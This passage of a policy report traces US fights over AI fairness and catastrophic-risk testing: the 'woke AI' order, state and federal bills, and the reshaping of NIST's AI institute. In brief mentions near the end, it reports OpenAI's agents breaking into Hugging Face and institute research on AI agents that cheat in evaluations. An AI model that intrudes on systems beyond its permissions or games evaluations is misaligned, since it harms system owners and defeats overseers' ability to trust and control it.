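In a later critique of state bills from 2025, FIRE accepted that preventing discrimination can be a legitimate aim for legislators, but objected to broad, vague rules that lead developers to suppress lawful speech. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, gave conservatives a warning when he discussed the lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. He wrote that if one state may punish output it dislikes, conservative states can pass a law punishing the opposite kinds of output.

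Many civil rights campaigners could accept a rule that limits fairness tests to decisions, such as who gets a loan or an interview, and exempts essays and conversation. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, mostly did this, and xAI sued anyway, so a clear boundary would reduce the conflict but not end it. Congress also found some bipartisan ground. In the same week as the Judiciary staff report, a House task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu published 89 recommendations on AI (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). One of the task force's 15 chapters dealt with civil rights and civil liberties.

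Among critics, free-speech groups offer the best support for separating the mandate. In 2026 the Cato Institute proposed that the testing standards in a federal AI bill be content-neutral and suppress nothing beyond a limited list of catastrophic harms. A body that tested only for help with weapons and cyberattacks would come close to meeting that request. But catastrophic-risk policy also raises free-speech concerns. Cato argued that the government's use of export controls in a dispute over two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, could restrict speech more than pressure against particular opinions would.

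### "Bias" changes its meaning

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that NIST remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidance on managing AI risk. These closely match three of the four items Cruz had mocked a year earlier. The fourth was the annihilation of the human race, but the plan supported testing for catastrophic risks. It gave the US institute the job of evaluating advanced models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

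The party that had promised to repeal the whole order kept a version of its catastrophic-risk testing and dropped its fairness work. It dropped misinformation and climate change at the same time, so it is hard to say how much fairness alone had damaged the joint mandate. But the sequence suggests that the doubts about catastrophic risk were weaker than the objections to fairness.

On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that a model not slant its answers and that developers not deliberately build partisan judgements into them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) notes that the order gave DEI as its example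 of an ideological dogma. The Space Foundation, summarising a September 2025 Senate hearing on the plan, described purchasing rules as the administration's main means of influencing how models behave.

Checking compliance with the second principle means testing for political neutrality. Agencies may ask a company for the results of its bias evaluations, and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives the example of a set of prompt pairs on political topics. (Russell Vought runs the White House budget office, which writes the rules for agencies.) A tester might ask a model for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and then for one against it, and compare their quality. Suppose the model helps equally with both requests in 85 of 100 such pairs, does better on the left-leaning request in 12 and does better on the right-leaning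 request in three. It is even-handed in 85 percent of pairs, with a net lean of nine pairs to the left.

Fairness testing of the hiring model measured how many people in each group got an interview. The essay test has no applicants who could lose out on a job, and no threshold like the four-fifths rule for judging whether a lean of nine pairs is too much. The same model could do well on one test and badly on the other, since it might write excellent essays for both parties and still reject Group B's applications. The remedies may also conflict, because a developer who improves a model's fairness results by training it to avoid stereotypes could then be accused of encoding DEI.

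The order's two principles can also conflict. On the minimum wage, where economists disagree, an accurate answer may look much like a balanced one. But a truthful answer on whether vaccines cause autism has to favour one side. Someone must decide which questions have two respectable answers, and conservatives objected to this sort of contested judgement in fairness tests.

Some evidence supports the conservative worry about slant. The Washington Post tested leading chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign press reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only a left-leaning view 43 percent of the time, gave both sides 47 percent of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view. With so few issues, the results depend heavily on which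 questions were chosen, but a gap between 43 percent and zero is hard to explain by that alone.

### The rules in force in late 2026

Several layers of purchasing rules now carry out the July 2025 order.

| Rule | Date | What agencies or companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| White House budget office memo | December 2025; expires after two years unless renewed | Put both principles into new contracts for language models; collect basic documents on each model |
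| Energy Department letter | May 2026 | Apply the principles and also assess civil rights effects and test for unfair outcomes |
| General Services Administration clause | Effective 19 October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers; accept government testing |
| Pentagon memo | 20 October 2026 | Follow the White House directives, using adaptable contract templates |

A company that breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem can lose its contract. Vought's memo doesn't cover national-security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It also exempts the development of general testing standards, so it doesn't affect the methods of a body like the US institute.

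The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) uses "bias" in both senses. It defines algorithmic bias as systematic unfairness in a system's outcomes and mentions the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably, but a page later it requires ideological neutrality. An office that wants an AI system must assess its civil rights implications before the department buys it, and later checks on companies include prompt-pair tests. Fairness testing evidently survived inside the administration that campaigned against it, at least on paper and in a department that also oversees nuclear weapons. For now, the letter exempts the contractors who run the department's laboratories.

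Companies disliked the political-neutrality rules for much the same reason that free-speech groups disliked fairness rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, drafted a standard contract clause. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported objections to the clause from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, including to its "unbiased AI principles". A trade association for large software companies argued that the standards were vague and exposed contractors to legal risk, and that no language model can be perfectly accurate.

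The GSA gave way on much of this. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone from the final version, and so has the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Some earlier critics welcomed the clause but still worried about how it would work, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The government kept the right to test models automatically for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Since the clause lists bias and ideological content separately, "bias" probably means something wider than political slant. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases biased output or weakens safety guardrails. The clause is therefore a small bundled mandate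 that lets one buyer check the same model for both bias and safety. It applies only to what the government buys, and the government can suspend a model at any time, so the mandate's neutrality depends heavily on who is in office.

### Anthropic and the label

Anthropic is the large AI company that has said the most about catastrophic risk, so it is a useful case for whether opponents also applied the "woke" label to work on that risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of frightening people in order to capture regulation and of wanting to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic-led states. Cruz had made the first charge in 2024. The second is stranger, because the California law that Anthropic had supported that year dealt with severe risks from the most powerful models, not discrimination.

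Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered within days. He listed policies on which the company agreed with the administration, including much of the Action Plan. He answered the charge of regulatory capture by noting that the California law exempted smaller companies. He answered the charge of political bias by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research group, that had found an earlier Claude model less biased than most of its rivals. A month later Anthropic published its own paired-prompt test, with results for several companies' models. The company was using political-neutrality testing to defend itself against an attack on its catastrophic-risk policy.

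That did not protect Anthropic for long. In 2026 the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, objecting to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its products, 商傳媒 reported. The Pentagon listed it as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

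By 2026 officials were using "woke" for Anthropic, which had defied them on military policy over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those issues have nothing to do with hiring audits, so separating the testing mandates could not have prevented the label. Still, the label hurt the company more than it hurt the tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses the US institute, indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune". The Pentagon's Emil Michael then said that the company's supply-chain designation still stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

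Opposition to regulation has outlasted disbelief in catastrophic risk. On 29 September 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" alongside an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. A bill that required catastrophic-risk testing and had no fairness clause would still conflict with that preference.

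## Votes on combined and separate AI bills

Congress has tried twice, in 2024 and 2026, to establish the US institute in law. Both bills kept testing voluntary, and committees approved them without a recorded vote against, but neither has become law. Meanwhile, state legislatures have voted on bills that impose binding duties on companies. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from imposing such duties.

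### The 2024 bill

The Democrat Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Republican Todd Young sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill authorised the institute to write voluntary standards and set up test beds for AI models at national laboratories. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it in the week of the vote.

Cruz saw the bill as an extension of Biden's executive order and filed dozens of amendments. One would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on regulations drawn from the order or from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, according to Axios. When the committee met on 31 July 2024, he moved to rescind the order. Democrats defeated the motion 14 to 12 on party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*. They also defeated an amendment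 that would have required congressional approval of international AI agreements, with Young the only Republican to join them.

Two of Cruz's amendments to the bill passed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). One barred people with links to large technology companies from AI policymaking. The other was the ban on federal equity and disparate-impact guidance, which Nextgov/FCW called the "no woke AI" amendment. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) then passed the amended bill by voice vote, so senators' individual votes were not recorded.

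Democrats could have stopped the "no woke AI" amendment with the same 14 votes. The accounts in Communications Daily, Nextgov/FCW and Transformer don't include any Democrat's explanation for letting it through, so their reasons have to be inferred. One was probably time. The session had already been postponed several times, the election was close, and an industry source told Axios that Cruz's amendments could take up time that other senators didn't want to waste. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, also wanted AI bills to have bipartisan support. Sponsors can rewrite a bill after the committee vote and before it reaches the floor, so Democrats may have regarded the amendment as a concession they could later take back. Rescinding Biden's order would have been a far greater loss for them, because the order had produced the institute.

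The amendment did more than separate the two mandates by leaving fairness out of the bill. Its ban applied to every federal agency, so it would have covered the EEOC's guidance on hiring software as well as the institute's work. Fairness campaigners therefore had good reason to prefer no bill to the amended one.

The bill never reached a vote on the Senate floor, and it lapsed along with a House version when that Congress ended in January 2025. The House Science Committee had approved the House version by voice vote in September 2024, with $10 million a year and a new name, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, complained that the bill underfunded the work and that the name change was unnecessary, but said she would vote for it anyway.

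Dropping fairness therefore did not lead to a law for the institute. This is weak evidence, though, because only five months of that Congress remained after the July vote, and most bills fail for lack of time regardless of their content.

### The 2026 bill

The next attempt came from a Republican-majority House. Jay Obernolte, who had also sponsored the 2024 House bill, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026 with three other Republicans and the Democrat Valerie Foushee (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0.

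The House Science Committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation to measure risks from AI, including risks to national and economic security. Companies could sign voluntary agreements to have their models tested to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules, and no government could use the information a company shared to regulate that company. The director could choose whether to publish results. The law would expire after five years.

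Fairness is not among the centre's duties. The director could evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", so the wording permits a bias test but does not require one.

According to the House Science Committee's record of the session, members accepted by voice vote Democratic amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking AI systems that do AI research autonomously. The last of these is a catastrophic-risk concern. Foushee withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments, which is weak evidence against the idea that child safety would be easier than fairness to combine with catastrophic-risk testing.

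A vote of 29 to 0 reflects preparation as much as agreement. Roll Call reported that in the same session the Democrat Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to pull a separate bill on data centres if she offered an amendment about the centres' effects on local communities. She didn't offer it, and the bill passed 34 to 1. If leaders keep divisive proposals from coming to a vote, a unanimous result can't show how members would have voted on them.

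Two votes on research funding better indicate how the committee's view of equity had changed. In September 2024 it approved by voice vote a bill, co-sponsored by its Republican chairman, to support AI research at historically Black colleges and similar institutions. In June 2026, still under Republican control, it rejected an amendment by Foushee to write a National Science Foundation programme with much the same purpose into law. These votes concerned grants rather than testing, but they suggest a fairness clause would have met more resistance in 2026 than in 2024.

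The main unresolved dispute was over funding. The bill authorised Congress to spend $20 million a year but didn't provide the money. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it after the chairman, Brian Babin, promised to settle the figure later.

The bill then stalled in committee, where PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, still listed it in late August. In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. The administration renamed the institute again in the autumn, so the bill now uses an outdated name for it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start over.

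Neither bill gave the institute fairness work by the time it left committee, so the two attempts did not test a combined mandate against a separate one. One bill forbade such work across the government, the other didn't mention it, and both stalled.

### Six state bills

States have voted on stronger measures, and they usually kept the two subjects apart. Six bills are the best known.

| Bill | Subject | Vote | Outcome | Position in late 2026 |
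|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Assembly 48–16, Senate 29–9 | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Not law |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Senate 29–8 | Governor signed it, September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Assembly 119–22, Senate 58–1 | Governor signed it with changes, December 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 |
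| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination | House 41–22 | Governor signed it, May 2024 | Legislature replaced it, May 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Discrimination | Senate 21–19 | Governor vetoed it, March 2025 | Not law |
| California AB 1018 | Discrimination | Passed the Assembly, June 2025 | Author postponed the Senate vote, September 2025 | Unfinished at the end of the 2025 session |

The catastrophic-risk bills won larger majorities than the discrimination bills. Two of the three catastrophic-risk bills became law and kept their main duties, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Of the three discrimination bills, only Colorado's became law, and it never took effect. Legislators delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed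 "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

California offers the clearest comparison because the same legislators considered catastrophic-risk and discrimination bills in the same years. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill, while the sponsor of AB 2930, a discrimination bill, dropped it after the Senate narrowed it to employment. In 2025 they passed SB 53, another catastrophic-risk bill, and postponed AB 1018, another discrimination bill. Party control can't explain the difference, since Democrats held large majorities throughout.

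The number of businesses affected might explain the different outcomes. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AB 1018 would reach any employer, landlord, lender or hospital that uses software to make important decisions about people, and each of those industries has its own lobbyists. If this explanation is right, a bill's chances might depend more on how many businesses it covers than on whether it addresses discrimination or biosecurity.

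Six bills are also too few to establish a pattern. Three became law, and if a bill's subject made no difference, at least two of those three would be in the catastrophic-risk group half the time by chance. The six are bills that attracted attention, so they aren't a random sample.

SB 1047 fits the pattern least well. It addressed only catastrophic risk, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and passed both chambers by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill did not account for whether a system was making critical decisions or using sensitive data. Lofgren, who would support the voluntary federal bill a few weeks later, had made a similar objection that August in a letter to the bill's author, arguing that it concentrated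 on hypothetical existential risks and largely neglected demonstrable ones, including discrimination.

Two prominent Democrats thus faulted SB 1047, a separate bill, for being too narrow, which is the most direct support for bundling in the state record. Their stated reasons may not have been their main ones. Large technology companies and investors were lobbying hard against the bill, and a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also did not address discrimination but was less strict. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have let the attorney general sue over severe harm, whereas SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure.

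Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094, a strict AI fairness bill, saying that it would burden the AI industry and that existing law already prohibited discrimination. A Democratic governor also cited innovation in rejecting a strict AI bill on catastrophic risk.

Texas's 2025 AI act, which Republicans supported, prohibits systems built with the intent to discriminate but specifies that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. This is some evidence that opponents of fairness rules in conservative states object to measuring unequal results, not to every rule against discrimination. An intent standard gives a testing body little to do, though, because it is hard to detect intent by running a model.

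### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have opposed the bill because of it. Opponents in the Senate set out to force a separate vote on the ban.

Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, tried to save the ban on state AI laws with a compromise. They cut it to five years and exempted some laws, such as those on child safety, as long as those laws did not place an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI. Blackburn wanted to preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from imitations of their voices. The exemption satisfied few people. A coalition of more than 130 organisations pointed out that laws aimed at AI burden AI by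 design, so companies could challenge nearly all of them.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which Cantwell's staff released just before the vote, collects objections to the amendment. Dockworkers feared automation, road safety campaigners worried about self-driving vehicles, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation mentioned laws on robocalls. Common Sense Media and youth groups spoke for children, and the National Conference of State Legislatures defended its members' powers. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also written to Congress to oppose the moratorium.

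None of the statements in Cantwell's collection mentions discrimination or catastrophic risk by name. The fairness and catastrophic-risk communities both opposed the moratorium, and Cantwell quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works on advanced AI. But even that group based its argument on children's safety and the ELVIS Act. Opponents united around a cause broader than fairness and catastrophic-risk testing, and neither was central to it.

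Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against removal. The margin overstates the strength of the opposition to the ban, because the outcome was clear once Blackburn had left and senators who had favoured a moratorium had little to gain by voting for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The length of the negotiations is a better guide to how divided senators were, since it suggests that the sponsors had thought a majority was within reach a day earlier.

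### Preemption in 2026

Supporters of a single national standard tried other routes to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court; states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband money | Stands, but Congress has not enacted it |
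| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | One "minimally burdensome" national standard | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three years of preemption | Sponsors moved part of it into a separate bill |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Treats laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars new state duties on developers in three areas | Sponsors are rewriting the preemption clause |

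Much of the executive branch's opposition targeted fairness rules. Trump's December order gave Colorado's discrimination law as its example and suggested that the law could force models to produce false results. The Justice Department and xAI sued over the same law, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. The order did not name California's catastrophic-risk law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states kept legislating, but the Colorado case shows that a threat of preemption can weaken a law without overriding it.

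In the June draft, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan offered to put the US institute into law in exchange for a three-year preemption of state AI laws, which Kelley (2026) described in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The institute would get $100 million a year for three years, FedScoop reported, five times what the House Science Committee approved that month. Catastrophic-risk campaigners did not accept this trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society organisations, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the preemption, while Republicans worried that the regulation would hold back innovation.

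Seven weeks later the sponsors took out the provisions on audits and transparency reports for leading developers and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The act would stop states from adding requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors or the states' own purchasing.

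That division could split the coalition. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with exactly the three areas that the FRONTIER Act would close to states. Discrimination laws mostly govern employers and lenders that use AI, and those laws would survive. A fairness group could therefore accept the Act and lose little, while a catastrophic-risk group would have to decide whether a federal law was worth the loss of future state ones. Broadband Breakfast has raised the open question of whether courts will read "developer" broadly. If they do, the exemption for users would protect less than it seems to.

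In November Trahan proposed a milder version called floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. If it works, both communities would keep what they have won in the states. But someone would have to decide which of two laws is stricter, and that is difficult when one requires more testing and the other more disclosure.

### Why blocking is easier than building

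The moratorium's opponents could defeat it without agreeing on a new law, because they only had to prefer the existing situation. Suppose a chamber of 100 has 25 members who want a moratorium and five groups of 15 who each value their own states' AI law on one subject (children, hiring, extreme risks, self-driving cars or musicians' voices). None of the groups cares much about other states' laws, but the moratorium would take something from each of them, so it fails 25 to 75.

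One of the 75 then proposes a federal bill with all five protections. Each member scores their favourite at +3 and each of the other four at −1, because a federal law would apply those four at home. The total is −1, so none of them votes for it. Cutting the bill to three protections raises the total to +1 for the 45 members whose favourites remain, which is six votes short. No version of the bill passes, although the same people defeated the moratorium three to one.

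This example depends heavily on state powers. Leaving the matter to the states lets Tennessee protect singers and California regulate large developers without either having to accept the other's law. A federal testing body can't allow this because it has one budget and one list of duties, which members must negotiate.

The record since 2024 fits the example. Broad alliances defeated the moratorium, and in December 2025 they kept a similar provision out of the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed a testing statute, whether combined or narrow. But most bills in American legislatures fail whoever opposes them, because a bill has to survive several votes and a possible veto. A narrow alliance of technology companies and investors also got the veto it wanted on SB 1047 after the bill passed both chambers. A broad alliance probably helps more in blocking bills than in passing them,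 and the evidence doesn't show that it is necessary for either.

A fairer test would compare broad and narrow campaigns against the same kind of proposal. The FRONTIER Act may provide the closest case. If fairness groups drop their opposition because the act doesn't threaten the laws they support, and the remaining catastrophic-risk groups then fail to stop it, that would be good evidence that the wider alliance mattered.

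### Other differences between the votes

Democrats ran the Senate committee in 2024 and Republicans ran the House committee in 2026, and each party found it easier to support an institute that its own president controlled. The change in voters' opinions after Trump took office fits this pattern. The shift from a 14 to 12 vote to a 29 to 0 vote could therefore reflect the change of president as much as the removal of fairness. The two votes also aren't directly comparable, because the first was on Biden's order and the second was on a testing body.

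Both federal bills were voluntary, and all six state bills were binding. Companies may like a voluntary institute because it can give them free expert testing and a government body to point to when critics ask about safety. Lofgren's support for one kind of bill and opposition to the other suggests that she cared more about whether a bill was binding than about its subject. Industry support followed the same pattern. OpenAI and Meta endorsed the 2024 institute bill and opposed SB 1047 within weeks of each other, and Anthropic backed SB 53 after legislators replaced most of SB 1047's liability provisions with disclosure requirements.

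The committee voted 29 to 0 in June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the break-in does not explain the vote. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the break-in prompted a bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. The break-in also helped bring about a House caucus on AI safety in November. Seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). In their launch statement, the members mentioned catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. An incident like the break-in gives sponsors of a narrow bill on catastrophic risk an obvious argument, but sponsors of fairness testing would need a different one.

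Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so the fairness side of the mandate will have more support there than it has had since 2022. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavier regulation and notes that their bills must survive a presidential veto. A fairness clause could help a testing bill pass the House but then lead the president to veto it.

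## The US institute under a broad and then a narrow mandate

Two presidents ran the US institute while Congress was still debating whether to establish it in law. Under President Biden it belonged to a programme that covered both fairness and catastrophic risk, but it lost its formal connections to fairness work within five months under President Trump. If those connections had made the institute vulnerable, its troubles should have eased after mid-2025.

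### The broad mandate

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the institute two days later. The order required NIST to write guidelines for adversarial testing of powerful models and to develop ways of measuring harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It gave most of the work on discrimination to other departments, such as Justice and Labor. The order therefore combined fairness and catastrophic-risk work across the government as a whole, but much less so within the institute.

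NIST's older work was broader. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that treats fairness as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Reva Schwartz was NIST's principal investigator for AI bias that June, before the institute existed. In July 2024 NIST added a companion guide on generative AI that lists twelve risks, including harmful bias and help with chemical and biological weapons. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the institute, led this work, but the two had people in common. Elham Tabassi, who had led the framework, became the institute's first chief technology officer.

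The institute's own work was much narrower. Its first draft guidance, in July 2024, advised developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In November and December, it and the UK institute published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The testers measured how well the models could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development, but didn't test either model for fairness.

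Fairness entered the institute's work mainly through its consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised on standards. Members signed a research agreement that encouraged them to work on finding and correcting discriminatory behaviour in models. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work members did.

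Opponents had little reason to notice these internal boundaries, because the institute and the fairness programme shared a parent agency, a presidential order and some leaders. The name "AI Safety Institute" could also have covered either kind of testing. When Cruz called the institute "radical" in July 2024, it had not yet published a test of any model.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The quarrel between the two research communities may have reached NIST's staff in early 2024. In March, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff members and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. He had led OpenAI's work on alignment, or making models do what their developers intend, and took the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. The staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise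 the institute's objectivity.

VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources but did not name the objectors or say how many there were, and later coverage elsewhere relied on its report. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April, according to NIST, and no resignations over the appointment seem to have become public. Some staff probably did object, but the report doesn't show whether there were few or many.

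The reported complaint wasn't directly about fairness testing either. A scientist who had never worked on bias could still have worried that a movement's beliefs about the far future would influence measurements. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a combined body would suffer from infighting, although it suggests that the 2023 arguments had left some distrust.

Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By then the institute had lost the presidential order behind it, its original name and most of its leaders, including almost everyone above him.

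### The narrowing in 2025

Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. That month the administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris. The institute also narrowly avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

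In early March NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement. Wired reported that the new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills members were expected to offer. NIST had cut the passage on discriminatory behaviour and the work on tracing and labelling synthetic content. It asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The 2024 Republican platform had also promised AI rooted in "Human Flourishing".

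Wired's story is better evidence than VentureBeat's because it compared the wording of two documents. The comparison shows that the new administration objected specifically to fairness work. But NIST deleted "AI safety" in the same edit, so a consortium that had never mentioned fairness would still have needed new paperwork.

The institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. In late May, according to Axios, an early draft of a press release called it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. No public account explains the change.

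In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He then gave the institute mostly national-security tasks. It would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, and help resist "burdensome" regulation by other governments. The list mentioned neither discrimination nor loss of human control. Limiting the tests to "demonstrable" risks also addressed Cruz's complaint a year earlier that the existential dangers were "all theoretical".

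The narrower mandate dropped fairness and the most speculative part of catastrophic-risk testing, at least on paper, but some work on control continued. The institute has since published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, and in late 2026 it issued guidance on handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate models.

The narrower mandate also included a new kind of bias test. In the July 2025 Action Plan, the White House asked for Chinese models to be evaluated for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points. Testers can ask a model about a subject such as Taiwan and count how often its answers repeat official Chinese claims. In a September 2025 evaluation, the institute found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. Such testing is close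 to testing for political neutrality. The administration had removed one disputed kind of bias testing and added another, though few members of Congress defend Chinese propaganda.

Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March reflect the separation of the two programmes, presenting the institute's national-security evaluations apart from the Information Technology Laboratory's work on trustworthiness. The slides list the instruction to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework under guidelines and standards. They still list the revised framework as a future product, eight months after the White House asked for it.

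### The consortium's group on "bias"

The consortium, which had grown to about 280 members, reappeared on 29 May 2026 as the NIST AI Consortium, with six task groups. NIST will run one of them, the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group (BENGAL), with IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services. The group will look for remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. These aims do not include fairness testing, despite the word "bias" in the group's name.

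NIST's description doesn't mention unequal treatment of groups of people. An analyst's model that regularly overstated the size of foreign missile arsenals would be "biased" in BENGAL's sense, but a hiring model that rejected applicants from Group B too often would fall outside the group's stated purpose. The misinformation task is odd because the Action Plan had asked NIST to remove that subject from its risk framework, though false information is an obvious problem for intelligence agencies even if the word "misinformation" is politically contested.

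Another task group will help develop tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for a programme run by the Information Technology Laboratory. That work could include fairness, although NIST doesn't say so. Work on catastrophic risk did better, since NIST restarted the consortium's old task group on chemical and biological security.

### Two directors in three months

By mid-2025 the institute did no fairness work, and the administration had chosen its name and written its tasks. The institute faced more trouble the next year, most of it from the White House.

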